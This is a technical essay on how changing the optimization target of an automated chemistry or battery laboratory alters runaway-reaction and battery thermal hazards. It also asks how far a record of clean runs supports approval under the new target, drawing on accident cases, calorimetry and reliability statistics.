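For a very fast reaction, X stays near zero, and stopping the pump stops the release of heat. If someone adds everything at the start, X begins at 100%. Reactants can also accumulate unnoticed, as in a polymerization that ESCIS describes. Operators were supposed to feed acrylic acid and a persulfate solution into a vessel at 100 to 105 °C over two hours. The persulfate pump ran intermittently or its inlet became blocked, so the vessel had received 80% of the acrylic acid mixture but only 10% of the persulfate. A little more persulfate then started the reaction all at once. The temperature rose rapidly to 130 °C, and the mixture escaped through the gaskets even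 though the safety valves had opened.

The cooling-failure temperature matters because losing control of the desired reaction can heat the mixture until it triggers a second reaction, such as decomposition (Stoessel, 2013, *Process thermal safety*). The second reaction can be far more violent. ESCIS gives a typical heat of reaction as 100 kJ/kg, enough to raise the temperature by 50 K, and the heat of a highly energetic decomposition as 2,000 kJ/kg, enough for 1,000 K. But in the synthesis accidents that ESCIS analysed, the primary cause was almost always a runaway of the desired reaction or unsuitable process control. Reviewers should therefore begin with the desired reaction.

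### Selectivity: a colder reaction with more heat in reserve

Chemists often cool a reaction to make it more selective. In the invented laboratory, this works if the side reaction, B's attack on P, is more sensitive to temperature than the main reaction. If each 10 K of cooling cuts the main reaction's rate to a half and the side reaction's to a third, going from 45 °C to 5 °C slows the main reaction 16-fold and the side reaction 81-fold. If 10% of the consumed A ended up as by-product at 45 °C, about 2% would at 5 °C. A laboratory that maximizes selectivity would therefore have good reason to run at 5 °C. One that maximizes yield would have less reason to, because a cold reaction may leave much of the A unreacted.

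The same cooling leaves more B in the vessel. If B reacts at a rate proportional to the amount of unreacted B, the accumulation at the end of a feed lasting *t* minutes is

X = (1 − e^(−*kt*)) / *kt*,

where *k* is the rate constant. With a 60-minute feed and *k* equal to one sixth per minute, *kt* is 10 and X is 10%. At 5 °C *k* is 16 times smaller, *kt* is 0.625 and X is 74%. The pump adds B at the same speed as before, but the reaction can no longer keep up.

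The following comparison uses a round 70% for the cold runs and assumes that the mixture decomposes above 120 °C.

| Run | Temperature (°C) | Concentration (mol/L) | Accumulation | Temperature after cooling failure (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 45 | 1.0 | 10% | 53 |
| Colder only | 5 | 1.0 | 70% | 63 |
| More concentrated only | 45 | 3.0 | 10% | 70 |
| Colder and more concentrated | 5 | 3.0 | 70% | 180 |

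Lowering the temperature alone raises the result by 10 °C, and raising the concentration alone raises it by 17 °C. Making both changes brings it to 180 °C, whereas adding the two separate effects would predict about 80 °C. The difference arises because accumulation and the adiabatic rise multiply, and accumulation is seven times larger while the adiabatic rise is three times larger. The target of selectivity plus low solvent cost favours making both changes at once.

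ESCIS warns against judging the safety of a synthesis by a fixed margin below the temperature at which heat first appears, a habit that makes this hazard easy to overlook. When a factory dries or mills a powder, any reaction that releases heat is unwanted, so a lower temperature is safer. In a synthesis, the reaction is intended, and the margin does not indicate how much unreacted material has built up.

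Stoessel's classification, which the pharmaceutical industry commonly uses, shows what the last row means in practice. Prach and Zhao explain in *Review on hazard classification methodology* that it compares four temperatures: the process temperature, the cooling-failure temperature, the temperature at which decomposition would take 24 hours to reach its maximum rate without heat loss, and the technical limit. The technical limit is the boiling point in an open vessel or, in a closed one, the temperature at which the pressure reaches its permitted maximum. The classification sorts processes into five classes, with 5 the most critical.

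If the invented laboratory uses an open vessel and a solvent that boils at 80 °C, and the 24-hour temperature is 120 °C, the first three runs belong to class 1. This class needs no special measures as long as the mixture does not stay hot for long. The fourth run belongs to class 4, so the operators would have to rely on a safeguard such as the boiling solvent, backup cooling or dumping the mixture. If that safeguard failed, the mixture would decompose. In a sealed vessel strong enough for 200 °C, the fourth run would belong to class 5, for which Prach and Zhao recommend redesigning the process.

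### How far to trust the 180 °C

Assuming no heat loss exaggerates the danger in small equipment. A few millilitres of liquid have a large surface area for their volume and cool quickly, while large unstirred masses lose heat slowly. In a vial, 180 °C is an upper estimate that the mixture may never approach. The same settings are more concerning in a one-litre vessel, since a litre at 3.0 mol/L can release up to 450 kJ.

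The formula can also understate the danger because it counts only the heat of the main reaction and assumes that the feed stops immediately, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* specifies. If the cooling failed at the start of a run in the usual conditions and the pump kept going, the reaction could heat the mixture by the whole 83 K, to 128 °C. The laboratory's existing record therefore depends on the pump stopping when the cooling fails.

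The largest uncertainty is the accumulation, which the comparison takes as 70% at both concentrations. That is reasonable if the rate depends only on how much B is left, but many reactions also go faster when A is more concentrated. For a reaction that depends on both reagents and has the same 10% accumulation in the usual conditions, the combined run would reach about 130 °C if the rate triples for every 10 K, but only about 63 °C if it doubles. According to ESCIS, a factor of two to three is normal. The same four settings could therefore be harmless or take the run well above the decomposition temperature, and nobody could tell which from the approved ranges.

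Reaction calorimetry can settle this. The chemists run the reaction in a vessel of one or two litres with the planned feed, stirring and temperature while the instrument continuously measures the heat output. In a heat-flow calorimeter, a thermostat keeps the mixture at a constant temperature by adjusting the temperature of the liquid in the jacket around it, and the temperature difference between mixture and jacket gives the heat flow. Adding up the heat over time shows how much of the reaction has happened at each moment and how much is left.

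Decomposition also happens below 120 °C, only more slowly. In another ESCIS case, a factory left 2,600 kg of molten product in an unstirred reactor over a weekend. The staff knew that the product lost 1% of its content per day at 90 °C, and they accepted the loss. The reactor burst on Sunday evening because the heat from this slow decomposition could not escape.

Optimizing for selectivity can create a similar problem after the experiment ends. In the early-stopped run described before, 60% of the A became P, 2% became by-product and 38% did not react. If the pump had added one equivalent of B and each molecule of by-product had consumed two of B, about 36% of the B would also be left. In the waste bottle, that mixture could still warm by 30 K at 1.0 mol/L and by 90 K at 3.0 mol/L, which could take a full, well-insulated bottle from 25 °C to 115 °C in the second case. However, rinsing solvent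 would dilute the waste, and a small bottle would lose much of the heat.

### Cost: less solvent and cheaper reagents

Solvent is often the simplest material to save. It absorbs heat without taking part in the reaction, so using less of it concentrates the energy in less liquid. Solvent can also protect the vessel by boiling, since evaporation absorbs heat. ESCIS calculates that 100 kJ, the typical heat from a kilogram of reacting mixture, would evaporate about 0.1 kg of methanol. A run with little solvent has less to evaporate, and it still needs a condenser large enough to handle the vapour.

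An industrial accident shows how much proportions can matter. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016) describes a plant that made synthetic resin by heating a mixture of monomers, the small molecules that link up into a polymer. The recipe called for 20 tonnes of dicyclopentadiene in a 40-tonne charge (50%), but an operator apparently loaded about 30 tonnes (75%). The reaction ran away, burst the vessel and started a large fire, killing three people and injuring eleven.

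The operator had gone outside the recipe, so this was not a permitted combination, and 40 tonnes is far more than any laboratory handles. But the same chemicals in the same equipment became deadly when one proportion rose by half. The staff were apparently unaware that the reaction was so sensitive to that proportion, and the safety valve was too small for the reaction that followed. If approvers had allowed any share from 50% to 75% without testing the upper end, an algorithm with a new target could have chosen the same mixture without making an error.

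A switch to a cheaper reagent is harder to judge. If the limits gave only the reagent's name, a purchasing manager could replace a 99.9% pure supply with a 97% pure one, and the laboratory would still be using the approved chemical. Impurities can speed up a reaction or make a mixture decompose at a lower temperature. *MAHBulletin* lists changes of supplier among the factors in past runaway accidents and recommends putting them through the management-of-change procedure. *Synthesis of 4-chloro-3-nitrobenzotrifluoride*, a study of a hazardous industrial reaction, includes the effect of impurities among the data needed for a thermal assessment.

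All the margins in the invented example are measured from a decomposition temperature of 120 °C. If an impurity lowered that temperature to 100 °C, each margin would shrink by 20 °C without any change in the laboratory's settings. Approvers can address this by including each chemical's grade and supplier in the limits. An optimizer with a cost target could then change quantities, but a person would have to approve a switch to a cheaper grade or supplier.

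### Throughput: short feeds, heat and gas

A laboratory that maximizes throughput, the amount of product per hour, will usually try shorter feeds. In the invented laboratory, the shortest permitted feed is 10 minutes. The table uses the simple accumulation formula and again assumes that the reaction rate doubles with every 10 K rise in temperature.

| Temperature (°C) | Concentration (mol/L) | Feed time (min) | Accumulation | Temperature after cooling failure (°C) |
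|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.0 | 60 | 10% | 53 |
| 45 | 1.0 | 10 | 49% | 86 |
| 45 | 3.0 | 10 | 49% | 167 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 10 | 21% | 113 |

With a faster feed at the usual concentration, the mixture is still below its decomposition temperature. At 3.0 mol/L, the faster feed puts it far above. Heating the vessel to 60 °C brings it back below, because the hotter reaction consumes more of the B as it arrives. Optimizing for throughput might well lead to the hotter setting anyway, since heat also speeds up production. But the margin at that setting is only 7 °C, and exploratory runs before it is reached could be colder.

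Short feeds also require faster cooling, even when nothing has failed. If the reaction keeps pace with the pump, the run with 1.0 mol/L and a 60-minute feed releases an average of 42 watts per litre, while the run with 3.0 mol/L and a 10-minute feed releases an average of 750. A cooling system that easily handled the first run might not hold the temperature in the second. Because a rise of 10 K doubles or triples the reaction rate, a small shortfall in cooling can grow quickly.

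Gas release needs a separate calculation. If the reaction also releases one mole of gas for every mole of A, a litre of mixture at 1.0 mol/L gives off about 24 litres of gas, or 0.4 litres per minute over an hour. At 3.0 mol/L with a 10-minute feed, the flow is 7.2 litres per minute, 18 times as much. A vent that was adequate under the old target could be too narrow, and temperature readings would not reveal this. Prach and Zhao point out that Stoessel's classes, which are based on temperatures, can be a poor guide here because gas from the reaction may bring a vessel to its pressure limit before the liquid boils. They suggest adding pressure to the classification.

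Their main example is the 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida, based on the CSB's investigation. The company was making a manganese compound in a 2,450-gallon (about 9,300-litre) reactor. The process ran at about 182 °C, but after a cooling failure the main reaction could take it to 199 °C, above the 24-hour decomposition temperature of 193 °C. On the day, the cooling did not start. Sodium began to react with the solvent, a reaction that in the investigators' tests raised the temperature by as much as 1,300 °C per minute and the pressure by about 2,200 bar per minute. The reactor exploded about ten minutes after the cooling failure, killing four people and injuring 28.

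T2 had not changed an optimization target, but the case shows how small the margins can be. The cooling-failure temperature was only 6 °C above the 24-hour temperature, a difference no one would notice during normal production. A new target that moved an experiment by a similar amount would be equally hard to see in the record of successful runs.

### Energy density: the score and the hazard rise together

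When the target is yield or cost, the hazard depends on where the best settings are. Energy density, the energy a battery stores per kilogram or litre, is more directly linked to hazard because a failing battery can release its stored energy as heat. A laboratory that raises energy density may therefore also be making a more dangerous product. Yang, Sung and colleagues (2026) confirm in *A Review of Failure Modes and Safety Strategies of Lithium‐Ion Batteries* that higher energy density often brings greater safety risks.

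A battery laboratory might have approval to vary both the nickel content of the cathode (the positive electrode) and the voltage to which it charges each test cell. When it optimizes for long life, it may choose moderate values of both. Changing the target to energy density favors higher values of both.

Noh, Park and colleagues measured the effect of nickel in *Comparison of the Electrochemical Properties of Layered Structure Li[NixCoyMn1-x-y]O2* (2013). They made six cathode materials with different proportions of nickel, cobalt and manganese and charged them in small cells to 4.3 V. They then heated samples of the charged material, still wet with electrolyte, and recorded the heat released.

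| Nickel as share of the three metals | Heat released (J/g) | Temperature of strongest heat release (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 512.5 | 311 |
| 0.5 | 605.7 | 290 |
| 0.6 | 721.4 | 264 |
| 0.7 | 826.3 | 242 |
| 0.8 | 904.8 | 232 |
| 0.85 | 971.5 | 225 |

Nickel-rich materials also have higher capacity, since nickel stores most of the charge. Noh and colleagues describe a trade-off between capacity and safety. From the lowest nickel content to the highest, the heat released rises by 90% and peaks at a temperature 86 °C lower. All six materials had the same voltage limit, so a laboratory could go from the top row to the bottom without exceeding it.

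These tests are more than a decade old and cover one family of materials, but newer work shows the same trend. *Thermal Safety Frontiers in Electrochemical Energy Storage*, a recent review, reports that cathodes decompose at lower temperatures as their nickel content rises. *Navigating thermal stability intricacies of high-nickel cathodes for high-energy lithium batteries* (2025) compares 15 materials in which most of the metal is nickel. Each has a critical state of charge, which sets its limit for safe operation. According to Levy (2025), in *A Path to Safer, High-Energy Electric Vehicle Batteries*, the researchers made more than 500 measurements and found that the materials become unstable beyond that point. The strength of the metal-oxygen bonds and the reactivity of the surface both affect where the critical point lies.

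If every material has its own critical state of charge, a laboratory cannot protect all of them equally well with a single maximum voltage. A limit set after testing a low-nickel cathode may allow a nickel-rich one to exceed its critical state of charge.

Charging to a higher voltage removes more lithium from the cathode, which increases capacity but makes the remaining structure less stable. *Deep Eutectic Polymer Electrolyte with Competitive Hydrogen‐Bonding Coordination* reports significant oxygen release from a cathode with 80% nickel when cells with a common polymer electrolyte reached 4.5 V. Oxygen is a particular concern because many electrolytes are flammable. That work aimed to find an electrolyte that reduces the problem, so the voltage at which oxygen appears does not depend on the cathode alone.

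The extreme case is overcharging. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mao and colleagues charged cells with 60% nickel past 170% of normal capacity. The cathode changed structure and released oxygen, metallic lithium damaged the protective layer on the other electrode, and the electrolyte broke down into gas. The cells could then rupture, and about 20 seconds later the core temperature jumped by more than 200 °C. No sensible approved limit would allow 170%, but if the software uses the wrong capacity for a new material, it could still overcharge cells to some degree.

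Good design can evidently offset much of the hazard added by higher energy density. *Atomic‐Scale Tailoring of Ni‐Rich Cathodes for the Development of Commercial Li‐Ion Batteries* describes nickel-rich cells designed for up to about 750 watt-hours per litre that passed all the safety tests for product qualification, including mechanical and thermal abuse. But a laboratory searching for new materials makes many cells that nobody has yet qualified, and when its target is energy density, it selects the most energetic of them for further work.

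### What an automated electrolyte campaign measured

*Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation* (Dave, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes a real battery experiment whose optimization target omitted safety. A robot called Clio mixed three solvents and one lithium salt and measured each mixture's ionic conductivity, which is how well ions move through it. Conductivity was the only target, chosen because it helps batteries charge quickly. Clio tried 42 of more than 1,000 possible mixtures in two working days.

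The best mixture had 40% ethylene carbonate and 60% dimethyl carbonate by mass, with 0.9 moles of salt per kilogram of solvent. Its salt content was well inside the permitted range, but it lay on one face of the permitted space because it contained no ethyl methyl carbonate, the third solvent. The reference mixture, which the researchers had chosen beforehand, was 70% ethyl methyl carbonate. The search had replaced all of this with dimethyl carbonate, which boils at about 90 °C instead of 107 °C. Because the target was conductivity, the difference in boiling point did not count.

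Dave and colleagues report no test of flammability or heat release. Their target was conductivity, which they describe as a preliminary objective, although Clio can work with several objectives at once. Clio also measured viscosity and density, but these were not part of the target. Omitting the flammability and heat tests was reasonable for their purpose, because the robot worked in a sealed box of dry argon, with samples at 26 to 28 °C, where a flammable liquid has almost no oxygen to burn in. The hazard during mixing would have been much the same whichever property they had optimized.

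The situation changed when the liquids left the box and a person filled small pouch cells with six of the robot's mixtures and the reference. The team charged these cells at increasing rates, then cycled them at the highest rate until they failed by losing capacity or exceeding 4.5 V. After the fastest charging step, the cells with new mixtures all delivered at least as much charge as those with the reference. Each cell had a capacity of 0.22 ampere-hours, and half the metal in its cathode was nickel.

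An electrolyte that does well in such a cell may behave differently next to a cathode with more nickel. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Interfacial reactions take the lead* that reactions between cathode and electrolyte play the dominant role in triggering thermal runaway in high-nickel cells. Conductivity does not measure those reactions. If a second laboratory took Clio's best mixture and changed its own target to energy density, it could select a high-nickel cathode. The mixture and the cathode could each be within its limits, but neither campaign would have tested how they behave together when hot.

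### Limiting the hazard instead of the settings

The permissive side can reasonably reply that all these examples show the original limits were poor, and that better limits would remove the problem for every target. Approvers can find the worst permitted combination and show that the equipment survives it, or they can limit the cooling-failure temperature directly.

The worst combination of settings may not be at a corner of the permitted ranges, so chemists have to find it before they can test it. In the invented laboratory with 1.0 mol/L and a 10-minute feed, the simple formula gives a cooling-failure temperature of 80 °C for a run at 0 °C and 78 °C for a run at 60 °C. For a run at about 28 °C it gives 93 °C, because accumulation is still high and the mixture starts out warmer than at 0 °C. Chemists who tested only the two ends of the range would underestimate the worst case by 13 °C. Even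 93 °C is below the decomposition temperature, so every permitted temperature and feed time would pass if the concentration were capped at 1.0 mol/L.

Without measurements of accumulation, cautious approvers would have to assume that all the reagent could react at once. Starting from 60 °C, the mixture could then warm by only 60 K before it reached 120 °C, which would limit the concentration to 0.72 mol/L. This limit is safe whatever the reaction rate, but it would rule out the runs near 1.0 mol/L on which the laboratory built its record. A day or two of calorimetry could provide the measurements needed to allow those runs.

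A direct limit on the cooling-failure temperature is more flexible. With a margin of 20 °C below decomposition, the approvers would require

T_p + XΔT_ad ≤ 100 °C

for every run. By the simple formula, a run at 45 °C and 3.0 mol/L would then need a feed of at least 27 minutes, because its accumulation could be no more than 22%. At 5 °C and 3.0 mol/L even the longest permitted feed of 120 minutes would be too short, so the software would refuse the run. With that feed at 5 °C it would allow concentrations up to about 2.0 mol/L. The laboratory could still look for selective and cheap conditions within that limit.

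The laboratory can also enforce the limit during a run. If the pump has added 0.5 moles of B per litre, complete reaction would have released 75 kJ. If the measured heat is only 55 kJ, the remaining 20 kJ could warm the mixture by 11 K. The software adds this to the current temperature and pauses the feed when the sum gets too close to 100 °C. This check would have detected the hazard from the blocked persulfate line only if the operators had also set it to count acrylic acid that had not yet received its initiator, so someone still has to understand the chemistry. The heat measurement also has to be accurate, which may be difficult in very small vessels.

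ESCIS would go further and treat safety as one of the goals of process development, so that a process returns to a safe condition even when its controls fail. Adding a penalty to the score for a high cooling-failure temperature would not achieve this, since a large enough reduction in solvent use could outweigh the penalty.

Batteries allow a similar approach. Approvers could replace the single maximum voltage with a maximum state of charge for each cathode material, set below that material's measured critical point, and block any material without such a measurement. They could also test the most energetic permitted cell inside the laboratory's enclosure. If the enclosure contains the cell's fire and gas, the laboratory can optimize for energy density without anyone having to predict which cells it will make. The cells it recommends would still need their own safety tests before being used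 elsewhere.

Each limit of this kind protects only against the hazard it covers. A cap on the cooling-failure temperature does not limit gas from a reaction that stays cool. The cap also works only if the assumed decomposition temperature is right, and a cheaper reagent could lower that temperature. If the approvers have set such limits for heat, pressure and waste, and based them on measurements, they have little new to assess when the target changes. A laboratory whose authorization consists only of four separate ranges and a record of good yields would need the calorimetry before its chemists switched the target to selectivity or cost.

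## Whether a record of reliable runs carries over

Calorimetry can show how much heat a cold, concentrated run could release, but not whether the laboratory can complete that run without help. The usual evidence that it can is a record of earlier runs. *Safe-SDL*, for instance, asks for hundreds of successful operations before a laboratory may run with a person only on standby. If the target changes, how much of that record still counts depends mostly on the conditions of the earlier runs and what makes runs fail.

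### What 600 clean runs prove

Suppose the invented laboratory has completed 600 runs toward its yield target, and nobody had to step in during any of them. A run that needs human intervention counts as a failure here, whether or not it was dangerous. If every run fails with the same probability q, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

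(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For 600 runs the bound is 0.5%. A laboratory with a true failure rate of 1% would complete 600 runs in a row without a failure about 0.2% of the time.

Nuclear engineers use the same calculation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the protection system of the Sizewell B power station went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. The paper also lists the conditions that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, attaches to the method: the tests must be independent and follow the same distribution as real operation, every failure must be detectable, and there must be more than 100 tests with no failures.

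A self-driving laboratory may not meet these assumptions even before its target changes. A protection system resets after each test, but the laboratory's algorithm chooses each run based on earlier ones, and residue in a tube can affect the next run. If the 600 runs were 60 groups of ten near-repeats, and the runs in each group succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 4.9% instead of 0.5%.

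The record was also never good evidence about rare accidents. A laboratory would need about 300,000 accident-free runs to show from the record alone that the chance of an accident is below one in 100,000 per run. Approvers have to get that assurance from a hazard assessment, under the old target as well as the new one.

### The same runs under the new target

Of the 600 clean runs, suppose that only 6 were cold and concentrated, and that the new target will put 80% of its runs there. The bound for the new mix takes three steps:

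1. For cold, concentrated runs, the 6 clean runs give 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%.
2. For all other runs, the 594 clean runs give 1 − 0.05^(1/594), or 0.5%.
3. For the new mix, the weighted sum is 0.8 × 39.3% + 0.2 × 0.5%, or about 32%.

Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that both hold is at least 90%. The bound has risen from 0.5% to 32% although nothing has failed and no limit has changed.

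Six clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 32%, but that figure is not a forecast. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) gives a single best guess of 1/(t + 2) for the failure probability of a class of inputs after t clean tests. With this formula, the estimate for the invented laboratory rises from about 0.3% under the old mix to 10% under the new one.

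Another way to express the loss is to reweight the old runs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this for AI systems whose existing tests do not match their expected use. Cold, concentrated runs make up 1% of the old record and 80% of the new campaign, so each gets a weight of 80. The other runs go from 99% to 20%, so each gets a weight of about 0.2. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative:

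(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 600² / (6 × 80² + 594 × 0.202²) ≈ 9.

The 600 runs are therefore worth about 9 under the new target.

Restoring a 0.5% bound for cold, concentrated runs would take about 600 clean ones. At one run per hour, roughly the pace of results in Möller and colleagues' RoboChem-Flex campaign, that is 25 days of continuous operation. A campaign of 40 clean runs, 32 of them cold and concentrated, would lower the bound for the new mix only to about 6%. Supervised first runs can therefore reveal common problems, but there are too few of them to replace the old record on their own.

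### Reliability theory for a changed profile

Software engineers have studied this problem for decades. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, noted that a reliability result applies to only one operating profile, and rescaled the result for a new one according to how often the program executes each part of its code.

Bishop and Povyakalo later worked out how high the failure rate could be under a new profile, given that no test has failed. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of the new profile and has nᵢ clean tests, a simple and cautious 95% bound is

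q ≤ 3 × (the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ).

The class with the most new use per old test alone determines the result. In the invented laboratory this is the cold, concentrated class, and the bound is 3 × 0.8/6, or 40%. The exact calculation gives 31%, with the full 95% confidence. Using the simple formula is equivalent to keeping 7.5 relevant runs (the six cold ones and 1.5 of the others) and discarding the rest because they do not fit the new mix.

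Bishop and Povyakalo give a very similar example. A system passes 3,000 tests across five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. The 95% upper bound on its probability of failure per demand is 0.1%. If the rarest class then grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 4.0%.

They also warn against an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which is equivalent to dividing 3 by the effective number of runs. In the invented laboratory it gives 32%, which is harmless. In their own example they report 0.2%, though the formula as printed gives about 0.6%, and both figures are far below the true 4.0%. Operators can use the effective number of runs, about 9 in the invented laboratory, to understand the loss, but they should not base an authorization on that method in general.

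A less demanding remedy is to test rare conditions in advance. In the same example, 300 extra tests of the rarest class, which add 10% to the total, limit the rise to 0.22%. With 300 extra tests in every class, the bound stays at 0.1%. A laboratory could likewise reserve some runs of its first campaign for regions that a later target might favour.

The larger the share of runs the new target puts in a region, the more extra runs the laboratory needs there. The invented laboratory's new target puts 80% of runs in the cold, concentrated region, so a 0.5% bound on the new mix would need about 480 runs there, 474 more than it has. Its old runs already cover the other 20%. If the new target put only 5% of runs in the cold region, 30 runs there in total would be enough.

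### What approvers believe before the runs

These bounds assume that the approvers know nothing about the new region beyond the runs. But they may have good reason to expect the equipment to work there. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use such beliefs without claiming more than they can defend. They state a few beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the final claim.

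Suppose the approvers are 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and they want to know how sure they can be that it is at most 0.5%. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 0.1% with probability 0.8 and just above 0.5% with probability 0.2. After n clean runs their confidence is

0.8(0.999)ⁿ / [0.8(0.999)ⁿ + 0.2(0.995)ⁿ].

Their confidence is 98% after 600 clean runs but 80.4% after six, barely more than they started with. Under the new target, almost all their confidence would come from the initial belief, so they would have to justify that belief with something other than the record.

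Several works extend the method in ways relevant to a laboratory. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies it to tests that may not be independent, such as successive runs of an optimizer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers cases where the record leaves it uncertain which kinds of failure occurred, and takes the lowest confidence that any possible reading of the record gives.

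The worst case also depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that an assumption can be cautious for one question and optimistic for another. Approvers who have calculated their confidence in a failure rate therefore cannot simply reuse the same assumptions to predict whether the next 40 runs will all be clean.

The closest analogy to a change of target comes from autonomous vehicles. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that stays in the same city with the same software while winter turns to summer. They criticize the common practice of reusing or discarding all the old evidence. They describe the operating conditions by how often each scenario occurs, not only by which scenarios are possible. Under that description, a change in frequencies creates a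 new context even if the limits stay the same, which the permissive position disputes.

In their example, the assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. They want to show that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, their confidence in this is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and further winter evidence adds very little.

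Even this modest credit depends on the new conditions being no worse than the old ones. The invented laboratory's approvers could hardly claim that, since the share of cold, concentrated runs rises from 1% to 80%. The claim would be easier to defend if the new target favoured warm, dilute solutions.

### What fails, and which old runs count

Some failures have little to do with the settings. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient can stop A-Lab at night and send an alert to a graduate student. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* simulated an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial as typical faults. A robot arm is probably about as likely to drop a vial of dilute solution as one of concentrated solution, so all 600 runs are evidence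 about how often it drops vials.

Other failures depend heavily on the mixture. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* lists phase separation, clogged dispensing and gels that set too early. It concludes that the most frequent failures come from violated constraints and poor models of what the equipment can handle, though it gives no counts. In the invented laboratory, a dissolved solid is most likely to precipitate and block a tube when the solution is cold and concentrated.

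Instrument drift and ageing reagents, both named in the same review, can also make an old run poor evidence even if its settings were identical. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) calls drift an implicit failure because the run finishes without an error message while its results become biased. Device errors and timeouts are explicit failures, which stop the work.

The approvers can therefore count the relevant runs separately for each cause. In this table, 100 of the old runs took place after the last calibration.

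| Cause of failure | What it mainly depends on | Relevant clean runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped vial | Robot arm and vial | 600 | 0.5% |
| Drifting sensor | Time since calibration | 100 | 3% |
| Blocked tube | Temperature and concentration | 6 | 39% |

The change of target affects only the last row, so the approvers know what to check. The chemists could keep the most concentrated permitted mixture at 0 °C overnight and see whether it stays clear and thin enough to pump. If the result justified raising the approvers' initial confidence about blockages from 80% to 95%, it would be equivalent to about 390 clean runs in the conservative calculation above. At one run an hour, those would take more than two weeks, compared with a day for the bench test.

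Knowing which conditions are harsher can also help. If blockages always become more likely as a solution gets colder and more concentrated, a clean run at 0 °C and 3.0 mol/L is also evidence about every milder setting. A laboratory that qualified under those conditions could keep its blockage record through most changes of target. The invented laboratory qualified at mild settings, so its record does not carry over to harsher ones. The assumption needs checking for each cause of blockage, because heat could make a mixture gel early even if it prevents solids from forming.

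The approvers must also decide which runs are similar enough to count. If they defined "cold and concentrated" more broadly, so that it covered 60 old runs instead of 6, the bound for the new mix would fall from 32% to about 4%. The right definition depends on whether the additional mixtures would flow, dissolve and react in the same way, so statistics cannot determine it.

Few published campaigns report how often runs fail. Möller and colleagues describe 26 runs in their RoboChem-Flex campaign, three of which were lost to analytical failures. At that rate, a laboratory would need a person about 70 times in 600 runs if every failure required one. In their contact-angle campaign, the platform returned no reading for 2 of 27 evaluations, and a third evaluation required a mixture that the platform could not make. *LabRobFail* (2026) offers more than 20,000 examples of robotic tasks in chemical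 laboratories with many types of failure, but its software injects the failures into a simulation, so they do not show how often real equipment fails.

Möller and colleagues' two missing readings also show how easily people could mistake the cause of a failure. A light behind the droplet had shifted slightly, and the image software could no longer trace the droplet's outline. Both failures occurred in mixtures with 30–36% ethanol, so people might have blamed the mixture.

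### When the target needs a new measurement

A laboratory can carry out every run reliably and still measure the new target badly. The hypothetical laboratory has to measure P, the main product, to score yield. Scoring selectivity also requires measuring a by-product that may amount to only 2% of the original A.

Suppose the instrument separates P from the by-product poorly and counts half of the by-product as P. In the early-stopped run, 60% of the A became P and 2% became by-product, so the instrument measures 61% and 1%. This error of one percentage point hardly matters for a yield target. But the measured selectivity is 61/62, or 98.4%, instead of the true 60/62, or 96.8%, so the error hides half of the impurity that the new target is supposed to reduce.

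A detection limit can do more damage because it can misdirect the search. Suppose the instrument cannot detect by-product below 0.015 mol/L, and 2% of the A becomes by-product. A solution that starts with 1.0 mol/L of A then contains 0.02 mol/L of by-product, which the instrument detects. A solution that starts with 0.5 mol/L contains only 0.01 mol/L of by-product, so the run appears perfectly selective. An algorithm maximizing selectivity alone would move toward dilute solutions because the by-product goes undetected there.

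The change of target can also reverse the effect of a failed measurement. When the target is yield, a missing product peak looks like zero yield, so the algorithm moves away from those conditions. When the target is to minimize an impurity, a missing impurity peak looks like a perfect result, so the algorithm runs more experiments near those conditions. Möller and colleagues set their software to stop after five consecutive results with zero yield or no peak. A similar rule for an impurity target would need another signal, such as the size of the main product's peak, to tell a pure product from a failed analysis.

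Even a single yield of zero can need investigation, because the number alone doesn't show whether it is real. The first run of their RoboChem-Flex campaign returned a yield of exactly zero, and the software marked the analysis as passing. At the operator's request, the AI agent examined the raw spectrum and confirmed that the instrument had made all 32 intended scans. It found a strong signal elsewhere but only background where the product should have appeared, so the zero was probably real.

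How the software records failures also matters. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) separates a valid experiment with a disappointing result from invalid evidence and from an operational failure such as a blocked line. Möller and colleagues' contact-angle program at first recorded every failure as 180°, far from the target of 65°. After it recorded 180° for the mixture that the platform could not make, the next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol, although better results lay above 30%. The agent later proposed treating failed measurements as missing and restarting with the 18 valid results. The next five runs had no measurement failures.

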